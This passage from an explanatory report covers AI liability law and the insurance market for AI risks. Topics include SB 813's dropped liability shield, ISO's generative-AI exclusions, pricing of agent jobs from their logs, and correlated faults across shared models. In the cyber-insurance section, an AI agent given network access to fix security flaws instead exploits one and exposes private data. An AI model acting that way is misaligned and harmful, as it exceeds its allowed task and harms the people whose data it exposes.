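The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or data that people do not use solely for their work. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt or Wolf River, and would not help the payroll company's clients. In most countries, a maker can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. Strict liability was attractive for a young technology mainly because it pressed makers to find new precautions, and this defence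 removes some of that pressure.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to make claims based on carelessness easier. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, and it would have allowed victims to demand evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless deployer therefore still depend on national rules, which differ across the EU's 27 countries.

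Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame somebody else. Courts had shown little sympathy for the autonomy argument anyway. According to Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt, a federal appeals court held in August 2026 that under the main American hacking law, a person, not the AI agent, accesses the computer. He adds that the hard part is working out which person. AB 316 does not settle that, so developers and deployers can still blame each other.

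Senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability under federal law. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products, allow people to sue over defects in federal court, and restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability. The RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers published certain information about how the models work. A doctor can check some of a model's advice, which is a reason to leave part of the responsibility with her, but the published information would not let her check all of it.

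Audit laws, such as the one in Illinois, can help plaintiffs prove carelessness, although they don't decide who pays. Plaintiffs need evidence of both what the developer knew and what other firms were already doing, and an audit can produce it.

### What became of SB 813

California's SB 813 is now law, but legislators weakened and then removed the liability shield that had made it controversial. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official text, which shows that Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 9 September 2026. Weil had written in July 2026 that the bill had failed.

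| Version | What certification or an audit does for a defendant |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which evidence can overturn |
| June 2026 | No protection in court |
| Signed September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

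The original bill would have let the state's attorney general authorize private organizations to certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that certification would have protected deployers and users as well as developers. In its example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. A deployer would also have had a reason not to look for faults, so that nobody could accuse it of intentional harm.

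Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace this defence with a presumption. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. This would benefit developers much less than it sounds, because the plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove a lack of care, and under the committee's wording a court could set the presumption aside once it saw evidence to the contrary.

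By the time of a July 2026 hearing, the bill's provisions, as listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), included no liability protection. AI safety groups supported that version, whereas consumer advocates had opposed the original. The final law requires a state agency to set up a scheme for approving independent verification organizations by January 2028, but developers don't have to use one. An approved organization can accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

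Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says an audit can help reduce a company's liability. That is right if the audit went well, but California's law makes every such audit relevant, so a plaintiff could also cite one that exposed a weakness the company had ignored. Nine days after signing the law, Governor Newsom ordered officials to meet some of its deadlines about a year early.

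### The arguments over a shield

Supporters of the original bill argued that AI changes too quickly for an ordinary regulator. They said independent experts could update their standards as the technology developed, and that the promise of protection would persuade developers to submit to them. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* expressed interest in the idea but warned against deciding too early what the standards should be and who should certify that companies met them.

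A shield can make a firm more careful if courts often make mistakes. In the invoice example, if courts hold half of all firms liable at random, tests that cost $2m save a firm only $2m in damages, because it may still have to pay for the failures that remain. If passing the tests guaranteed protection, they would save $2.5m, and the firm would run them. Unlike Tesla, the firm would also know in advance what the law required.

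This works only if the certifier requires the right tests. Suppose a rival certifier accepts a $0.5m check that lowers the chance of the $100m failure only from 5% to 4%. The shield means the firm would owe nothing after a failure, so it has no reason to pay for more than this check. Its potential victims face $4m in expected harm, which brings the total cost to $4.5m, compared with $3m if the firm had run the full tests.

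The Judiciary Committee expected certifiers to compete in this way. Weil compares them to the credit-rating agencies that gave generous grades to risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of those investments chose which agency to pay. Defenders of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods and also takes money from manufacturers. Weil replies that people who buy a toaster want it to be safe for themselves, so its maker benefits from a strict test, whereas people who buy an AI model care much less about whether it might harm strangers.

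Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, had an interest in the scheme because it hoped to become a certifier. But two industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill, partly because terms such as "heightened care" were vague and certifiers had to be independent of AI companies.

Lawyers who represent injured consumers made the most practical objection, which is that a company can already tell a court it met a respected standard, and the court can give that as much weight as it deserves. The final version of SB 813 largely adopts this position. Connecticut is piloting a compromise in which certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it. Because AI standards are new and untested, it is better to treat an audit as evidence than as protection from liability. That protection would make more sense for a narrow product with well-understood faults, such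 as the invoice agent, if someone other than the developer chose the certifier.

### What the suits have changed

So far, the cases have mainly made it harder for a company to end a claim early. Garcia's product claims survived a motion to dismiss. In April 2026, a federal judge let a suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut continue alongside a similar case in state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). Chat records help families connect a death to a system, and neither courts nor legislators accept that a machine alone can be to blame. No trial has yet tested whether plaintiffs can prove causation, and claims by people who never used the system are the least certain.

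Strengthening just one step can change a firm's decision. Suppose, under strict liability, that people notice 80% of the invoice agent's failures and trace 80% of those. If the share of claims that succeed rises from 60% to 90%, the $2m tests save the firm about $2.3m instead of about $1.5m, so the firm runs them.

Some developers changed their products after families sued. In September 2025, about a month after the Raines filed their suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. In November 2025 Character.AI, whose main product is conversation, took the costly step of barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This came thirteen months after Garcia sued and six months after she won her early ruling.

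These changes came after the suits, but the companies faced other pressure too. Federal regulators demanded information from both companies in September 2025, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate the same month. Character.AI said it had acted in response to news reports and questions from regulators. The suits may have led to some of those reports and questions, and so influenced the company even if it never expected to lose in court.

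OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 is weaker evidence that lawsuits affect deployment. Several families had already sued over the model, but nothing published connects the decision to their claims.

The lawsuit that most clearly affected a safeguard concerned a single user. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs. Her lawyer said the court had done in less than a day what OpenAI had refused to do for months. Unlike damages, the order protected her before she was hurt, but only because she already knew who was threatening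 her and which system he used.

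## The insurance market for AI risks

A company that loses a lawsuit over an AI system will usually ask its insurer to pay, and it can often do so under a policy that doesn't mention AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* gives several examples. General liability insurance, which covers injury and property damage to outsiders, can pay for a self-driving vehicle's crash. An employer whose AI hiring tool discriminates may be able to claim on its employment practices policy. Cyber or property insurance may help a business that has to stop work because its logistics software failed. Fenwick, another law firm, adds technology errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance, which pays when software that a company provides to clients fails.

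Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI losses. The insurance broker Aon says more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under silent cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

For the firm with the invoice agent, silent cover works like a flat premium, because the insurer never asks about the agent. Insurers may also underestimate the risk they carry. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The survey questions differed, but together the results suggest that many underwriters are too confident.

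Silent cover can also lead to disputes after a loss. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* describes a company that lets an AI agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one and exposes private data. Most cyber policies assume a break-in, but here there is no hacker, and the company gave the agent access. In August 2026 most cyber insurers were clarifying how their policies applied to such events rather than excluding them. Some were discussing exclusions for an agent that makes an expensive decision while working as designed, and for a model whose failure harms many customers at once.

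### What the new exclusions remove

General liability insurers have gone further. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published six forms excluding generative AI in July 2025. About 82% of American property and casualty policies build on ISO's forms, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, so ISO's wording can spread quickly. The table compares three of the forms with an exclusion written by the insurer W. R. Berkley.

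| Exclusion | Type of policy | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
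| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, E&O, fiduciary | Claims arising out of the use or development of any AI, statements about AI, or AI regulation |

Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as libel. ISO defines generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Berkley's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, Berkley's definition would probably include a spam filter, and Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that it could include machine assistance that companies have used for years.

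The words "arising out of" make the ISO forms broad too. In an example from Rosanes, a contractor uses AI for a single estimate on a building job. If that estimate contributes to an injury, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. Some insurers exclude claims "in any way involving" generative AI, though Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) says buyers can often negotiate such terms.

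Policyholder Pulse, which takes the side of insurance buyers, expects courts to limit these AI exclusions. Judges normally read an exclusion narrowly, and they dislike one that removes most of what the buyer paid for. If any part of a lawsuit might fall within the policy, the insurer usually has to pay to defend the whole suit. But there was still no leading case on AI exclusions in July 2026, according to Carrier Management.

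The ISO forms matter less for the invoice agent than Berkley's exclusion does. A misdirected payment injures nobody and damages no property, so a general liability policy would probably not have covered it even without them. Berkley's exclusion is a greater threat because a software firm would expect to claim on its E&O insurance if its agent lost a client's money.

### From a filed form to a customer's policy

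American insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July 2026. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of these were in force. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives 2,369 as the number filed, all for general liability, but Rosanes's account is more detailed and includes several kinds of policy.

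Even a form that is in force may not appear in any customer's policy. Big “I”, an association of insurance agents, explains in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* that insurers file forms to keep their options open, then decide case by case whether to apply them. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. The count also seems to include the same insurer's form once for each state. Big “I” reports that seven insurers made more than 60% of the AI filings in early 2026.

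Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at ISO's parent company, Verisk, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law describes their rollout as limited. The filings therefore show that insurers could add exclusions at renewal, but they don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

Regulators are unlikely to stop the AI exclusions. According to Big "I", regulators had approved over 41% of them and rejected less than 1%, mostly for vague or overly broad wording. Customers may have more influence. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if they imposed AI exclusions. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has a financial interest in opposing them.

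An exclusion can make a wealthy firm more careful, because the firm then bears the whole loss. The judgment-proof firm with $40m would still skip the tests, and its victims would lose the money that silent cover might have paid.

Broad exclusions can also discourage safer methods. Suppose a contractor working by hand has a 2% chance of causing a $1m injury, and a well-tested AI tool would cut that to 1%. His insurer covers the injury if he works by hand, but he could have to pay the $1m himself if he uses the tool. A small contractor will probably keep working by hand, even though he is twice as likely to cause the injury that way. This is a strong objection to an exclusion that treats verified and unverified systems alike.

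Analysts quoted by Big “I” expect insurers to develop two kinds of exclusion. Some would be absolute, and others would restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an outsider can audit. The second kind would give the contractor a reason to choose a tool with good evidence behind it, even without a discount.

### What AI policies cover

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. According to Reuters, Armilla AI, AXA XL and Munich Re cover risks such as a model performing worse than expected, false or misleading outputs, and intellectual property infringement. These policies can pay for a bad output even without a security breach, so they suit AI better than the usual cyber policy does.

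The available cover is small for a large developer. A Munich Re spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that its policy for errors by AI models has limits of up to $50m. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but nobody sold it. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, makes a similar case. Both companies hope to profit from providing the missing cover. Small businesses may have trouble finding cover too, since Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-licensed insurer that replaced the cover contractors lose through the exclusions.

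The terms of an AI insurance policy can narrow its coverage further. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover only a model named in advance and used for its stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most current AI models.

It makes sense for a policy to name a specific version of a model if the insurer has tested that version, because the cover then applies only to a system the insurer has evidence about. But a deployer could lose its cover when the developer updates the model, which would give it a reason to delay even an update that fixed a fault. An insurer could avoid this by testing updates quickly and covering the old version in the meantime.

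Insurers often base these policies on simulations of how likely the system is to make errors, which the Wall Street Journal calls a de facto audit. In the invoice example, a policy with a $50m limit would have a fair premium of $2.5m without verification and $0.5m with it. If the insurer passed on the full $2m saving, that alone would cover the cost of the tests.

Neither Reuters nor the Wall Street Journal gives a premium for any AI policy, or an example of a customer who paid less after better test results. Trout and colleagues propose pricing policies by test scores, which they say the industry has yet to develop. Several of them work for companies that sell or arrange insurance, including QBE and Aon. An insurer could show whether better test results lower premiums by publishing quotes for the same AI agent before and after its developer fixed the faults found in testing.

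Customers may not pay enough for thorough testing. Trout and colleagues cite a Geneva Association survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it. On a $100,000 premium, an extra 10% is $10,000, which has to cover the added claims as well as the testing. The insurer would need tests it could run cheaply or reuse for many customers.

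### Pricing an agent from its logs

The records that agents already produce are one source of cheaper evidence. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose pricing each job from its trace, the log of everything the agent did. They argue that pricing the model as a whole makes little sense, since the same model can be harmless in a test environment and disastrous in a bank.

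Their software rates each action by whether anyone can undo it, how much it could affect, how uncertain its outcome is, how late in the job it comes and how clearly the agent caused the result. The rating for irreversibility multiplies the others, so an agent that only reads files cannot generate a claim. Fixed rules then combine these ratings with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim, *E*, and the average of the worst 5% of claims, *T*. The premium is

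*P* = (1 + *θ*)*E* + *λT*.

Here *θ* covers the insurer's costs and profit, and *λ* is the charge for being able to pay in a bad year. If *E* is $1,000, *T* is $10,000, *θ* is 0.2 and *λ* is 0.3, the premium is $4,200, of which $3,000 is for the worst cases. A precaution that prevents rare but very large losses can therefore lower the premium a lot.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs. A single price for the product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job, compared with $569 for the price based on traces. That improvement is partly built in, because the same rules set both the trace-based price and the losses. The simulation is more useful for showing how a flat price affects the market. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and left, which raised the price for those who stayed.

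They also used logs from 1,000 real coding jobs, though they still calculated the losses with their own rules. When the software sent the riskiest 18.8% of jobs to a reviewer, the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers had to check 51.3% of the jobs to get the same result.

When the software had to pick the more dangerous of two real coding jobs, it was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An expert review left 295 of 300 loss estimates unchanged, which supports the rules but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. None of the results come from insurance claims, and Xu and colleagues say their figures should guide the choice of policy, not serve as premium rates.

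Better prices alone did not change the worst losses in the simulation, because customers took the same precautions whatever the price. The study therefore can't show whether risk-rated premiums make firms more careful. An insurer might still require precautions, because they made more of the simulated jobs worth insuring. With a high charge for bad years (*λ* = 1), 51.5% of the jobs were worth insuring without any intervention and 67.5% with the best available control.

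The method works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, such as the invoice agent. Xu and colleagues don't think ordinary insurance can price a general-purpose agent that sets its own goals, because its past jobs don't predict its next one well enough. Even for narrow agents, good prices didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent. With *λ* at 1, premiums covered claims and expenses in 79.8% of cases, up from 4.5% without the charge, but fewer customers bought the policy.

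### When one fault reaches every policy

Suppose an insurer sells $1m of cover for invoice agents to each of 1,000 businesses, and each business has a 1% chance of losing the full amount in a year. The expected claim is $10,000 per policy. If the failures are independent, about ten businesses claim in a typical year and more than 20 claim in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer with $20m available can almost always pay.

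Now suppose every business uses the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that hits all of them together. The expected claim per policy is still $10,000, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other. In that year, its $20m would cover 2% of the claims.

Selling more policies helps an insurer only if the failures are independent. The table shows the standard deviation of the average claim, which measures how far that average typically is from $10,000.

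| Number of policies | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9,950 | $99,500 |
| 1,000 | $3,150 | $99,500 |
| 10,000 | $995 | $99,500 |

Xu and colleagues give a formula for the general case, in which some failures are independent and others share a cause. As the number of policies grows, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)².

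Here *q* is the chance of a shared fault, *S* is the average claim per policy if the fault occurs, and *I* is the average claim per policy if it doesn't. In the example, *q* is 1%, *S* is $1m and *I* is zero. The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula, so the insurer can't remove this risk by selling more policies.

The actual market is close to the extreme case, because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer with thousands of customers may in effect be insuring only three models. If its customers were split equally among three models with independent faults, the standard deviation would fall only from $99,500 to about $57,400.

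Shared faults also raise the price of cover. To be sure of paying $1bn, the insurer needs about that much money on hand. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, this adds about $50,000 to the cost of each policy, five times the expected claim. If failures are independent, the insurer needs $10m of spare capital, and the same charge adds $500 per policy.

A deployer can't repair the model, but it can limit the damage. If every business set a payment cap that halved its loss, the insurer would save $5,000 per policy in expected claims and about $25,000 in the cost of capital. An insurer that understood this should offer a large discount for the cap. Verification by the developer would be worth even more, since it could make the fault less likely for all 1,000 businesses. But their insurer has no contract with the developer, so it can't reward the developer through the premium.

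Excluding the risk is easier, and Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused when an outside company's model fails. This would make AI cover safer to sell but leave deployers uninsured against the fault they are least able to prevent. The exclusion would also require logs detailed enough to show whether the model or the deployer's own software had failed.

### Anthropic's insurance and its cash

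The largest developers face the same shortage of cover. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophe. It also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. The $50m limit at Munich Re suggests that this warning describes the current market, not just a remote danger that a prospectus has to disclose.

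The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities and a copyright settlement that insurance did not fully pay for, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). That settlement, with authors, was for $1.5bn. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) had already reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers would not fully cover AI risks.

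An uncapped indemnity can make a developer more careful because it restores the incentive to test, which the liability cap removed in the payroll example. But one fault could trigger indemnities to many customers at once, leaving the developer with the same correlated loss that insurers want to avoid.

Anthropic could pay much more than it could a year earlier. It had $20.28bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The passage of the prospectus quoted on thezvi lists $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments at 30 June 2026, a total of $131.7bn.

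In 2025 Trout used a $20bn liability to test whether a developer would be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages in full). That liability would have taken nearly all of Anthropic's money at the end of 2025, but only about 15% of it six months later. A developer with $10bn could lose at most half of the $20bn, while Anthropic would bear all of it if courts made it pay.

Anthropic's cash doesn't guarantee that it could pay a very large damages award. The company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and if it failed, its computing suppliers would compete with victims for its remaining assets. A disaster might also make it impossible to raise more money. $131.7bn would cover about 13% of the loss from the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's example.

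For a loss of $20bn, the judgment-proof problem therefore now applies mainly to deployers and smaller developers. For losses of hundreds of billions, it still applies to Anthropic too. This weakens part of the case for making the richest developers buy cover. A policy with a $2bn limit, like the one in Trout's later plan, would add about 1.5% to what Anthropic could pay. Its main value would be that an insurer would inspect the company and could refuse to cover it.

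Insurance could also influence managers directly. Directors-and-officers insurance protects executives who are sued personally, and Sellers reports that its cost is rising for Anthropic. According to the Wall Street Journal, the venture capitalist David Sacks has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. Executives would then have a strong reason to act on such reports, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them. Insurers could weaken the second incentive by refusing cover only if managers had ignored a report.

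### Databases, bonds and government guarantees

Trout and colleagues expect that private insurers could absorb, with some strain, catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses they suggest several other sources of money, and they want better data on losses of every size. Spreading a loss makes it easier to pay, but it encourages people to be careful only if those who are careful pay less.

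Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues propose incident databases, which can help insurers set prices, though they don't spread losses. Insurers may prefer to keep their claims data secret, but Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes so fast that old data will soon lose its value anyway. A database also has to record how much people use each system. Otherwise, ten failures in a thousand jobs would look the same as ten in a million, and a more popular product could seem more dangerous. Even a good database will provide little information about catastrophes that have never happened.

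A developer or insurer can sell catastrophe bonds to investors, with the proceeds held in a separate account. If a defined disaster happens, the money pays for losses and the investors lose some or all of it. If not, they get it back with interest. Reti and Weil have proposed such bonds for AI. The money is raised before any disaster, so a bond helps where a developer could not pay for the losses or insurers lack capital.

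A bond can also put a price on risk. Suppose a developer raises $500m for a year, and investors see a 2% chance of losing it all. They will want at least $10m more than ordinary interest. If verification convinces them that the chance is only 1%, the developer saves $5m. That saving depends on investors being able to judge the verification, and they have no more past catastrophes to learn from than insurers do.

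A bond's effect on a developer's incentives also depends on which disasters trigger payment. If the bond paid after a catastrophe at any of five equally risky developers, a developer that eliminated its own risk would lower the extra interest by only a fifth. A bond tied to one developer's failures gives that developer a better incentive, but someone then has to establish whose system caused the disaster. AI bonds may also be harder to sell than hurricane bonds, because an AI disaster could bring down technology shares too, causing many investors to lose money on both at once.

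Some people in the industry have called for a government guarantee. The best argument for one is what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers stopped covering terrorism. Construction projects halted and airlines could not fly until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues warn that if insurers withdrew in the same way after an AI disaster with about $100bn in direct damage, it could cost the American economy several trillion dollars. A guarantee could prevent that even if it didn't make developers more careful.

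A government guarantee, like federal reinsurance, only spreads the loss unless the government charges more for riskier models. If private insurers covered the first $20bn of losses and the government covered the rest for free, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would add $2m to a fair premium and leave taxpayers with the other $98m of expected harm. Since prices for such risks are hard to set, the government could instead refuse the guarantee to any developer that had not verified its model. Officials would then have to judge the tests, but would not need to put an exact number on the risk.
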